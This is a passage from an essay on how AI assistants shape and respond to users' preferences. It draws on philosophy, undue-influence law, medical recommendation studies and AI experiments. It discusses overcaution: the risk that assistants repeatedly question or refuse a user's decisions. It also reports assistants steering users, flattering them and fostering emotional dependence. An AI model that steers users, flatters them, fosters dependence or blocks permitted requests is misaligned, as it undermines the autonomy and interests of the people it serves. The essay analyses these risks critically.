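Epistemic integrity is the most useful of these against one-sided truths, because it concerns what the person ends up believing. If a month of accurate remarks leaves Mara with a worse estimate of how often freelancers go without work, the assistant has failed. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is thin, and they limit this condition to factual errors, so it can't determine how much she should care about going without work.

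Reflective endorsement relies on the judgement of the final self, so it is open to the laundering objection. Coherence has a different weakness, which is that it can rate a preference instilled by a cult above one that a person is deliberately developing. Elsa's wants, identity and values may all favour jazz after the cult has finished with her. Daniel's would have been less coherent in the weeks when he was still making himself listen.

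Bounded influence is the easiest to examine because it comes with a formula. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences we would expect on average under each policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The system must keep Δ(t) below a cap at every step and keep its sum over all steps below a budget B. Suppose the assistant moves the weight Mara puts on independence by 0.05 a month, and the weight would otherwise have stayed the same. After seven months the gap is 0.35, and the assistant has used 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 1.4 of its budget. If it then never mentions freelancing again and her preference doesn't change, the gap uses another 4.2 over the next year. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than one that wears off, so the formula would penalise a teacher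 whose pupils keep their love of algebra.

The formula can also miss influence altogether because it compares averages. Suppose Mara's weight would stay at 0.5 without the assistant, but the assistant will push it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, depending on a chance remark in the first conversation. Her expected weight is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, even though her weight is certain to change by 0.4.

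Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. For a teaching system, it might be what a human tutor would have done, which would be fairer to the algebra teacher. But the result then depends on the choice of baseline, which the formula doesn't specify. They also leave the cap and the budget open and say that other sets of conditions could be reasonable. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They argue that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, which would include an assistant that remembers its users and talks to them for months.

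### Learning to value something new

Daniel was what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls an aspirant, someone who works to acquire a value that they can so far only partly grasp. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes aspirants as in conflict between the outlook they are leaving and the one they are trying to reach. A rule that rewards coherence could therefore discourage them.

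Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, summarises the standard example of a student in a music class. She wants to appreciate music for its own sake but doesn't yet, so she promises herself chocolate for getting through a symphony. Callard thinks such a student acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. This reason depends partly on what the student cares about now, such as her grade, and partly on what she will care about if she succeeds. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that we can't analyse learning a new value as satisfying the values we already have. If she is right, an assistant that served only a user's existing preferences couldn't fully explain why it should help that user learn to love music.

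Callard thinks that parents, teachers and lovers help transform aspirants, but typically only if the aspirants take part, and that this help supports the aspirants' own work without replacing it. This suggests another mark, which is how much of the work the person did herself. Mara would do well on it if she had suspected in February that working for herself had some value she couldn't yet see, and had then talked to freelancers and taken on a small job to find out. She would do less well if she had mostly read suggestions and agreed with them.

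Approving of a value doesn't count as this kind of work. Callard argues that we can endorse only what we already value, so we can't acquire a new value by endorsing it. When Mara says she is glad to care so much about independence, she is speaking as someone who already cares about it.

Effort isn't a reliable sign either, since Elsa may have worked very hard for the cult. And people often acquire good values without trying, as when somebody moves to a city for a job and comes to love it.

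Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and facing a challenge. Those were good enough reasons to keep going, and in time he enjoyed the running itself. If he is right, many new values grow out of old ones in ways that other people can follow. An assistant could then ask Mara which of her older wants freelancing would serve. If she mainly wants her manager to stop rewriting her copy, moving to another employer might work just as well.

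Katsafanas also observes that Callard's aspirants always have people to learn from who already hold the value. An assistant can describe freelance life, but it has never waited for a client to pay. It might help Mara more by suggesting that she talk to freelancers.

### When there was no earlier want

So far, the person has had an earlier outlook to compare with the later one. But Mara may have had no view about freelancing in February, and psychologists have found that having no prior view is common.

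In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. In a made-up example, one bet offers a 90% chance of £4 and the other a 30% chance of £12, so both are worth £3.60 on average. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win, but asked for more money to sell the other one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. If people had a fixed ranking of the two bets, choosing and pricing should have produced the same ranking. Slovic, Lichtenstein and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result.

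By the same logic, "Would you rather be your own boss?" and "How much salary would you give up to be your own boss?" could produce different preferences in Mara. Neither question would necessarily distort a truer underlying preference.

Some people who try to improve others' choices hope to work out what a person would want without her biases and steer her towards that. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) objects that where she had no ranking of the options, they are inventing one. But there are limits to how far preferences are constructed. In his example, a long-standing vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak, but her choice among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might change with the company or even the font on the menu.

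Hausman proposes relying on rules of thumb about what is generally good for people, such as that fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse. He thinks these can justify mild steering as long as people can easily choose otherwise. "Save a few months' living costs before you resign" is probably such a rule, but "freelancing is better than a salaried job" isn't. His approach would therefore let the assistant steer a user towards saving but not towards freelancing.

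### Helping someone build a preference

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that an assistant that only asks questions fails people who don't know enough to answer them. Someone buying her first hiking boots knows her size and budget, but if she has never heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole, she can't say how deep she wants them.

They borrow three categories from economics. For a search feature, such as price, asking people is enough. For an experience feature, people need to see examples before they know what they like. For a credence feature, they need an explanation. A feature's category depends on the person as well as the product.

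In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten of its features. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so we don't know how many people would have given the same answer a day later.

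The paper's benchmark, CoShop, tests AI agents with 300 simulated shoppers, based on the records of real people who bought clothes or rated films and books. Each shopper has a hidden target, an item that the real person went on to buy or rate highly. At first she knows only a few of the features she cares about, and she discovers others when the agent asks, shows or explains in the right way. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the features she has discovered, so an agent can recommend the right item and still fail because she doesn't recognise it.

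Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time when it received the shoppers' full preferences at the start, but shoppers who had to discover their preferences in conversation ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with those who sometimes needed examples or explanations. None of the five models exceeded 56% for any type of product.

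Saracay and colleagues found that all five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. Their descriptions of items also tended to repeat what the shopper already knew. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its score rose from 36% to 46%. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can fail people by telling them too little, though newer models may do better.

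The simulation can't show whether an assistant steers a shopper's preferences, because a hidden target fixes them in advance. Once the agent explains a feature, the simulated shopper forms the preference that matches her target, however the agent worded the explanation. An agent that said serious walkers all choose deep lugs would get the same credit as one that explained what deep lugs are for. Mara has no hidden target, so the wording could determine what she comes to want.

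The three categories are still useful for her. The assistant can ask what salary she needs and explain how sick pay and pensions work for the self-employed. She may not know whether she likes working alone until she has tried it, perhaps with a small job at weekends. If she came to want to freelance in this way, the assistant would have played a large part in forming that preference, but there would be little reason to respect it less than the one her father gave her.

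The assistant would still have to decide what to explain first and what to leave out. Some defenders of nudges argue that because every presentation steers people in some direction, choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

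A developer could check for this kind of bias by comparing the preferences that different people form with the assistant's help. Suppose an assistant helps a thousand people who have no settled view about their careers. If those with savings and a liking for solitude mostly come to want freelancing, and those with new babies and no savings mostly come to want to stay in their jobs, their preferences reflect their own circumstances. If nearly everyone comes to want freelancing, the preferences probably reflect the assistant's influence. The check works only for choices where different answers suit different people, because agreement is no sign of bias when one answer suits nearly everyone, as when a doctor's patients come to want to wear seat belts. It also needs many users, so nobody could run it on Mara's conversations alone.

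## Does an assistant owe extra scrutiny to wants it caused?

Jonas, another invented user, has the same job, employer, manager and savings as Mara. He has never asked an assistant about his career, but his friend Eva, a freelance illustrator, spent the summer telling him to go freelance. In October, he and Mara both ask the assistant for a resignation letter. Their requests differ only in where the want came from.

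Extra scrutiny means checking Mara's want more carefully than Jonas's before acting on it, without necessarily refusing her. Since Mara and Jonas are equally adult and equally bored, the assistant needs a reason to treat them differently. Any duty to apply extra scrutiny falls on the developer, who decides how the assistant behaves.

### Responsibility and gain

Someone who gives a stranger directions and then realises they may have been wrong should run after her. A bystander who sees her heading the wrong way has a weaker duty to intervene, or none. The assistant is like the person who gave directions in Mara's case, and like the bystander in Jonas's. If the assistant talked to Mara about freelancing for months and hardly mentioned sick pay, that omission may be part of why she is resigning, and the assistant can easily correct it.

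This argument assumes only that the assistant should care whether its advice was bad, not that it was. But people don't usually follow up on advice they give. Someone who recommends a restaurant to a friend wouldn't normally call on the evening of the booking to ask whether the friend still wants to go. A responsible adviser should check more when the stakes are higher or the advice is more likely to have been flawed.

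The assistant's developer may also gain from the want if people who are planning to leave a job use an assistant more. Training on ratings could favour replies that keep them planning. Eva may have interests too, such as wanting company on weekday afternoons. Jonas knows her well enough to allow for that, but Mara can't easily tell what the assistant's training has favoured.

If training has tilted the assistant's advice towards freelancing, the same tilt may affect which questions it asks when it checks her wish to freelance. So the argument from gain supports a check by somebody else at least as much as a check by the assistant.

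### When her words are partly its own

An assistant that defers to Mara relies on what she says as evidence of what she wants. That evidence is weaker if she is repeating what the assistant told her.

Suppose that, before she says anything, Mara is equally likely to value independence over a steady salary or not. Without earlier advice, 80% of users who value it say so, and 20% of the others say so too, perhaps after a bad day at work. If she says it, the probability that she does value it is

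0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Months of advice might raise those rates to 90% and 50%, because people pick up phrases they hear often. The same statement then gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from a general rule. Advice makes a statement weaker evidence of a value whenever it raises the likelihood of making that statement by a larger factor for people who don't hold the value than for people who do.

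At 64%, Mara still probably means what she says, and an assistant that overrode every user in her position would be wrong about nearly two thirds of them. It would do much better to check by asking her about something its advice hasn't touched. Suppose 70% of people who value independence answer that question one way, compared with 30% of the others. If Mara answers that way, the probability rises to 81%, slightly above where it would have been without any advice. If she answers the other way, it falls to 44%, and the assistant has a reason to talk further with her before drafting anything.

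So far, the advice has changed only what people say. It may also change what they value. If it turned half of those who didn't value independence into people who do, the starting probability would be 75% instead of 50%, and her statement would give

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 84%

Advice that really changes what people value can therefore make their statements about their preferences more reliable than before. Once Mara truly values independence, there is no longer reason to suspect that she is only repeating a phrase. Any remaining objection has to be to the change in her values, and the argument about evidence doesn't support that objection.

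Eva's enthusiasm would weaken Jonas's statement in much the same way. But Eva has known him for ten years, so when he repeats her view that freelancing would suit him, the assistant learns something new. When Mara repeats the assistant's view, she may be repeating a guess it made in April.

### How much to discount

Language models don't handle returned claims well without special training. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports that only relayed earlier ones, and the prompts said so. After eight relays, models trained only on correct probabilities shifted their estimates by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move from 50% to 73% with no new evidence. The researchers trained other copies with an added penalty for changing their estimates when a report added nothing, and these copies drifted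 about 90% less. They still responded to reports of new observations, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore all reports.

The experiment used invented reports about yes-or-no questions, and each prompt showed where every report came from. An assistant that has only the note "User wants to freelance" has no information about where that want came from, and training can't supply it.

It is also possible to discount too much. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for estimates with normally distributed errors. If k estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

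k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Apply this loosely to Mara, and suppose she tells the assistant on ten occasions that she wants to leave. If the statements are unrelated, they count as ten. If they all come from one suggestion and add nothing, they count as one. At a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 1.8, so the nine repetitions are together worth less than one fresh statement but more than nothing.

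A common remedy is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models, using problems where they could calculate the right probability exactly. The instruction was correct when three reports from one source were exact copies. When the reports shared a source but had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case and became less accurate. Their answers were almost exactly right without it, but with it they were typically off by about 21 percentage points, based on the reported increase in squared error.

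Between March and October, Mara went to work every day, looked at her bank balance and talked to friends. If the assistant treated everything she said after its first suggestion as a repetition of that suggestion, it would ignore most of what she had learned.

### One adviser, millions of users

Eva's advice affects Jonas and perhaps a few other friends. Elsewhere, other friends are advising people to stay in their jobs, so across a country friends' mistakes partly cancel out. A popular assistant's mistakes don't cancel out in this way, because the same bias affects its advice to many users. If five million people ask it about their jobs, and a slight bias toward quitting leads one more in a hundred to resign, that adds 50,000 resignations.

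Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a further problem. One AI adviser and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same quantity. The adviser learns from the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Users treat the adviser as an independent source, although it has partly learned its view from them, so they count their own beliefs twice. The paper proves that the group almost certainly never settles on the truth if

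(N − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1

With a single user, at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself, but with 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 on both sides are enough. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give less weight to a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge from outside the loop counteract the loop. The model also concerns questions with one answer for everybody, so it applies better to what freelance copywriters earn than to whether Mara would enjoy being one.

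This is a strong reason for somebody to watch the assistant's advice, but a weak reason to question Mara. If the assistant has the wrong figure for freelance pay, it will check her belief against that same figure. A developer that compares many users is more likely to find the error.

### What is wrong with checking

Mara could fairly complain that the assistant spent the summer steering her and now makes her justify herself, while Jonas gets his letter at once. Scrutiny can easily become more paternalism from the system that caused the problem. How serious this is depends on what she has to do. If the assistant mentions sick pay in one sentence and then gives her the letter, it hardly restricts her. If it asks five questions first, it restricts her more, and if it suggests that she sleep on it and repeats this the next day, that starts to look like a refusal.

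On the coherentist view of autonomy, the want is also hers, whatever caused it, as long as it fits the rest of her outlook. That may be right, and it is compatible with the arguments for scrutiny. If a stranger wants to turn left because she was given bad directions, we can tell her that the station is on the right without questioning whether the want is her own.

A rule that requires checks whenever the assistant has influenced someone would penalise good advice, since good advisers influence people a lot. If users find the checks annoying, a developer could avoid them by making the assistant so vague that it never clearly influences anyone. This objection seems to me the most damaging to a simple rule. It still allows a narrower rule that requires a check only when influence is combined with something else, such as a decision that is hard to reverse or an important fact the assistant left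 out.

Questioning a user's preference also influences it. "Are you sure you want to give up a steady salary?" draws Mara's attention to the loss, and she may conclude that the assistant has changed its mind. The assistant can reduce this effect by asking what she might regret about leaving and about staying. It should also ask only once. Suppose a user is quite certain but has a 10% chance of sounding hesitant each time they are asked. An assistant that asks five times, looking for hesitation, has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of hearing it at least once.

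The privacy objection is harder to answer. To know that it caused Mara's want, the assistant needs a history of what she said about her job, her manager and her money. To compare her properly with Jonas, it would also need to know about Eva. It is odd to give up people's privacy to protect their autonomy. But the assistant can record only what it suggested. "Assistant suggested freelancing, March" reveals less about Mara than "values independence", though it still shows that she has been discussing her work. If she has switched memory off, the assistant usually can't know what it caused, and it would be unreasonable to make her turn it on for this purpose.

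### Undue influence

Under the doctrine of undue influence, English courts can set aside a gift or contract if one person obtained another's consent by misusing influence over them. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It combined eight appeals involving wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Most of the wives were resisting a bank's claim to the house and said that their husbands had unduly influenced them to sign.

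Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, explained that the court looks at "how the intention was produced", a phrase from an 1807 case. Influence can be undue if it involves threats, or if one person trusts another to look after her interests and he puts his own first, even if he never openly pressures her.

Such abuse is hard to prove, so the law helps the person who complains. If she shows that she placed trust in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court will infer undue influence unless he produces evidence against it. He needs a stronger explanation if the transaction looks worse for her. In some relationships she doesn't have to prove the trust, because courts conclusively presume that a parent has influence over a child, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient. But they don't presume that the influence was misused. Lord Nicholls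 thought it would be absurd to suspect every birthday present to a parent or every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fee.

The law therefore also rejects a rule that would require extra scrutiny because of influence alone. Mara might be able to show that she trusted the assistant, but her resignation doesn't call for much explanation, since bored people with irritating managers often resign.

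The judgment also sets out what a third party must do when there is a risk of undue influence. A bank has to take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, but it doesn't have to find out whether he pressured her. Lord Nicholls thought the necessary questions would outrage many wives, and called such an inquiry "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive". The bank only has to take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical consequences, normally by getting confirmation from a solicitor who has advised her. If it actually suspects that her husband has misled her or that she isn't acting freely, it must also tell her solicitor the facts behind its suspicion.

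The House of Lords said that the Court of Appeal had gone much too far in requiring the solicitor to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he wasn't satisfied and she persisted. The solicitor should explain the risks and say so if he thinks the deal is bad for her, but a competent adult may make an unwise decision for her own reasons. He should decline to act only if it is glaringly obvious that somebody is grievously wronging her.

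Independent advice also offers limited protection. A person can fully understand a gift and still make it under someone's influence, so courts treat outside advice as only part of the evidence. For Mara, a new conversation with the same model would be a poor substitute for independent advice, because the model would still have any bias it had before. The Lords did, however, allow the husband's own solicitor to advise the wife, mainly to save money, as long as he had no conflict of interest and acted only for her in giving that advice.

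The comparison with an assistant is weak in several ways. Undue influence cases usually involve a transaction that benefits the influencer, and a court can undo it. Mara's resignation gives the developer little, and no court will set it aside to get her job back. The doctrine would fit better if the assistant had talked her into buying something from its developer. A court also hears both sides afterwards, while the assistant has to act immediately with an incomplete record. And in the guarantee cases, the husband, the bank and the solicitor have separate roles. An assistant that checks Mara's want acts as both husband and solicitor, because it is advising her on a want it helped form.

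### Doctors and the preferences they follow

Medicine has a closer parallel to the circle in Mara's case. When two treatments are about equally good overall but have different side effects, doctors are supposed to let the patient's preference decide, though their own recommendations may shape that preference.

In *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (2017), Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues followed men with early prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals. For these men, guidelines accepted either active treatment (surgery or radiation), which can cause impotence and incontinence, or surveillance, which means living with an untreated cancer. The researchers asked the men beforehand which they would want and recorded their appointments. Active treatment was given to 82% of patients whose urologist recommended it and 5% of those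 whose urologist recommended surveillance. The men's earlier preferences didn't predict which option they got.

It didn't predict what the urologists recommended either. They mainly went by age and how aggressive the tumour looked under a microscope, and discussed patients' interest in sex in fewer than 15% of appointments.

These men stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer, and a man who expected to want surgery could sensibly change his mind when he learned his tumour was low-risk. The researchers also didn't assign recommendations at random, and they recorded which treatment each man received, which isn't the same as what he had come to want.

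An experiment fills part of that gap. Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, asked 201 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. They read about surgery and physiotherapy, which work about equally well for most people, and rated their preference from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). In a recording, a doctor then told them the choice should depend on their own preference, but also recommended one of the treatments, which was assigned at random. Afterwards, the average rating was 3.5 among those who heard surgery recommended and 5.6 among those who heard physiotherapy recommended. Their attitudes to the treatments differed in the same direction.

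So telling people to follow their own preference didn't stop the recommendation from changing it. The injury was imaginary and the researchers measured the effect immediately, so the experiment can't show how long such a preference lasts. But if a doctor had made the recommendation and then done what these participants said they wanted, the doctor would partly have been following the recommendation.

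Asking patients why they prefer something might help to expose this. In *The views of women and their physicians on decision-making*, a study of treatment for stress incontinence, doctors asked women which option they preferred but rarely asked why, mostly because the women volunteered their reasons. The more strongly a doctor favoured an option, the more they tried to steer the patient towards it.

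Satisfaction does little to distinguish good guidance from steering. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports on 250 men who recorded what mattered to them before their appointments. Only the doctor's recommendation was associated with choosing active treatment, yet the men were very satisfied. The researchers suggest that doctors may have considered the men's preferences in ways the software didn't measure. Alternatively, the men might have come to like what their doctors recommended.

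Doctors can't solve the problem by keeping quiet. *Cancer Patients' Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making* warns that patients can suffer when clinicians withhold all guidance and leave them alone with the decision. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that doctors give the reasons for a recommendation, or wait to hear what the patient wants before deciding whether to make one. With Mara, the assistant could have followed the second suggestion by asking her in March what she wanted from work before mentioning freelancing. That would have taken less effort than any check in October and been much less irritating.

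Doctors have advantages that the assistant lacks. They know roughly how men with a given tumour fare under each treatment, while nobody has comparable figures for bored copywriters. A urologist also typically advises on one decision over a few appointments, and doesn't bring up surgery in conversations about other things. But a patient can't operate on himself, so a doctor who refuses to operate has far more power over him than an assistant that declines to write a letter.

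### Checking, disclosing and refusing

People who argue about extra scrutiny often have different duties in mind. An assistant might have to check a want before acting on it, tell the user that it helped form the want, or refuse to act on it. The arguments support some of these duties much more strongly than others.

The evidence argument for checking a user's preference is strongest when her words closely match the assistant's, when she has said little else, and when the decision is hard to reverse. It gets weaker as she adds her own reasons and experience. Responsibility is also a reason to check, but mainly to check the assistant's own advice, which it can review for factual errors and omissions without asking her anything.

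Responsibility and gain both support disclosure. The law has a modest version of this duty, under which a lender must tell a guarantor about unusual features of a loan that make it worse for her than she would naturally expect. Mara would naturally expect answers about pensions to stick to pensions, and she may not realise how many of them ended with freelancing. The assistant can tell her. The experiments with warnings and labels suggest that disclosure may not weaken her want, so the assistant still has to correct any errors. But disclosure gives her information she can't easily get elsewhere, and leaves the decision with her.

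Neither duty requires the assistant to refuse. Even at 64%, the evidence favours her, and refusing would replace her judgement with the assistant's present one. The Lords' exception for glaring wrongs suggests roughly how extreme a case would have to be. Their example was a poor man who gives all his property to his own solicitor. An assistant should likewise refuse if a user it has advised for months wants to sign over her savings to the assistant's developer.

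Mara and Jonas are both about to do something hard to reverse, so a good assistant would mention notice periods and sick pay to both of them. Only Mara needs to hear that the assistant has been bringing up freelancing since March, often when she had asked about something else, and has said little about the drawbacks. It can tell her this in two sentences, and if she still wants the letter afterwards, it should write hers just as well as it writes Jonas's.

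## How should an assistant treat a user's wish to keep relying on it?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines offering to improve someone's life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if she can't satisfy it within an hour. That never happens, because Parfit gives her all the drug she needs. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and she otherwise lives as before.

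Some theories of well-being, which Parfit calls summative, add up all of a person's fulfilled desires and subtract the unfulfilled ones, giving stronger desires more weight. If an addict's fulfilled desire for an injection each morning counts for 10 and her unfulfilled wish not to be an addict counts for 1,000 (made-up numbers), these theories imply that the two balance after 100 mornings and that the drug improves her life from then on. Parfit finds this implausible, since all she has gained is a craving and the means to satisfy it.

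He suggests counting only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He rejects the alternative of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have, because someone in great pain would rather not have her desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts. The woman would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards would prefer to be cured. Her desire each morning is only a local one, and she already took such desires into account when she formed her global preference.

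Mara, who now freelances, opens the assistant every morning and asks it to plan her day. Her requests, her ratings and her daily return to the app all express local preferences, but they don't show whether she wants to be someone who plans her days this way.

The assistant helped form Mara's wish to keep relying on it, as it helped form her wish to freelance. But the developer gains little from her freelancing, whereas it gains a subscription from her reliance. She also resigned only once, while she can consult the assistant every day, and each consultation may strengthen her wish to continue. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of preference helps most when they conflict, as in his example. If Mara also approves of her reliance as a whole, the assistant may have shaped that approval too.

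Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the drug is bad for her at all. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it at the time, so the injections should be pleasant, much like a morning coffee. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" prejudges the case, because a standard textbook defines addiction by distress or harm, and Parfit's case involves neither. Her global preference might also be a mistake, like a disapproval of innocent pleasures that comes from a strict religious upbringing. He thinks such a craving is bad only if the supplies run out.

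This reply seems right for harmless habits. A daily want isn't bad just because a product created it. But a user can't count on keeping an assistant, because a company can change or withdraw it, and her habit may not be harmless.

### Saving effort, losing skill, keeping company

Mara relies on the assistant to add up her invoices, write first drafts of her brochures, and chat with her on afternoons when she misses the office.

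The invoices are the easy case. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, accept that losing a skill to a machine is often fine. A programmer may get worse at writing code unaided and still be better off if she produces better code with the assistant than she ever did alone. They worry much more about losing the ability to make decisions and form one's own values.

Mara could lose a skill she needs if she keeps relying on the assistant for brochures. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had mainly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, students gave each other good feedback while they had AI prompts, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were gone. That study didn't look at long-term effects, so the students may never have acquired the skill.

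Mara's approval of relying on the assistant for copy depends on her ability to tell good copy from bad. Imagine that 20 of every 100 drafts contain a serious flaw. In her first month she notices 16 of those 20. After two years of light editing she notices 4. As far as she can tell, the assistant's error rate has fallen from 16% to 4%, and she would sincerely say it had become more reliable. The actual rate is still 20%, and she approves of the assistant more because she has become worse at spotting flaws.

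Buijsman and colleagues describe two things that make this worse. AI systems seldom show signs of failing, so people don't feel the doubt that would normally make them check. Long reliance can also lower people's confidence in their own judgement, which makes them less likely to overrule the system when they should. Her endorsement of the reliance is therefore weakest when she has lost the skill she needs to judge it and nothing else would reveal the mistakes. A client will probably query an invoice that the assistant added up wrongly, and may complain about bad copy. But if she asks the assistant every week how to handle a difficult friend and its advice is mediocre, nobody will point that out to her.

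Their account of autonomy has two parts, competence and authenticity. A person's values are authentic when they are really her own. They suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. Mara might gradually come to care more about finishing a brochure quickly than about its quality. If she can't see that this has happened, her satisfaction with the assistant doesn't mean she endorses the change.

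The evidence for such hidden changes is still limited. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, but the researchers tested them on only one further task. Buijsman and colleagues only conjecture that small shifts build up over years. Their condition is also easy to meet, since Mara could become aware of almost any change if somebody pointed it out, so in practice it matters more whether somebody has pointed it out.

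### Four weeks of daily conversation

Reliance on an assistant for company is harder to assess than reliance on it for tasks such as writing a brochure, because there is no finished work to judge. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

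People who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people are more or less lonely after a month of ChatGPT than after a month without it.

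More surprisingly, in the randomised comparisons, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than text users with the same amount of daily use. People assigned personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own.

These differences are small, and comparing people "for the same amount of daily use" is a problem. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and text users averaged 4.4. Comparing two people who each spent about six minutes a day therefore matches a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user, who may well be more dependent regardless of the voice's effect.

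Participants also received $100 for completing the study, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). On average they talked for only slightly longer than the required five minutes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to who would have come back without pay.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people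 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people would keep wanting something while liking it less, as can happen in addiction. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had got used to the cold ones.

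Wanting didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. At the end of the month, they also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future about 6 points higher, adjusting for their intention at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that an assistant's manner can produce part of the wish to keep using AI for company.

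The evidence that wanting outlasts liking is a little weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, including those with the cold versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, as we'd expect if people dislike endings. But sadness rose more steeply with the warm versions, and participants felt less understood by the AI over the same period.

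About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some would have done so by chance, because ratings go up and down, so comparing versions is more informative. About 4 more people in 100 showed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. The difference was about 9 in 100 when the warm version was paired with emotional topics and the cold one with political topics. So most people didn't become dependent in this sense, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could produce the pattern in a great many of them.

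After a month, people who used the warm versions did not differ detectably from those who used the cold versions in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. This shows that a developer can increase the demand for AI company without any visible benefit to the people who want it. AI company may still be useful, because nobody was randomly assigned to go without it.

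The effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version with the strongest effects. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

### Flattery and difficult goodbyes

A user may also want to come back because the assistant takes her side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

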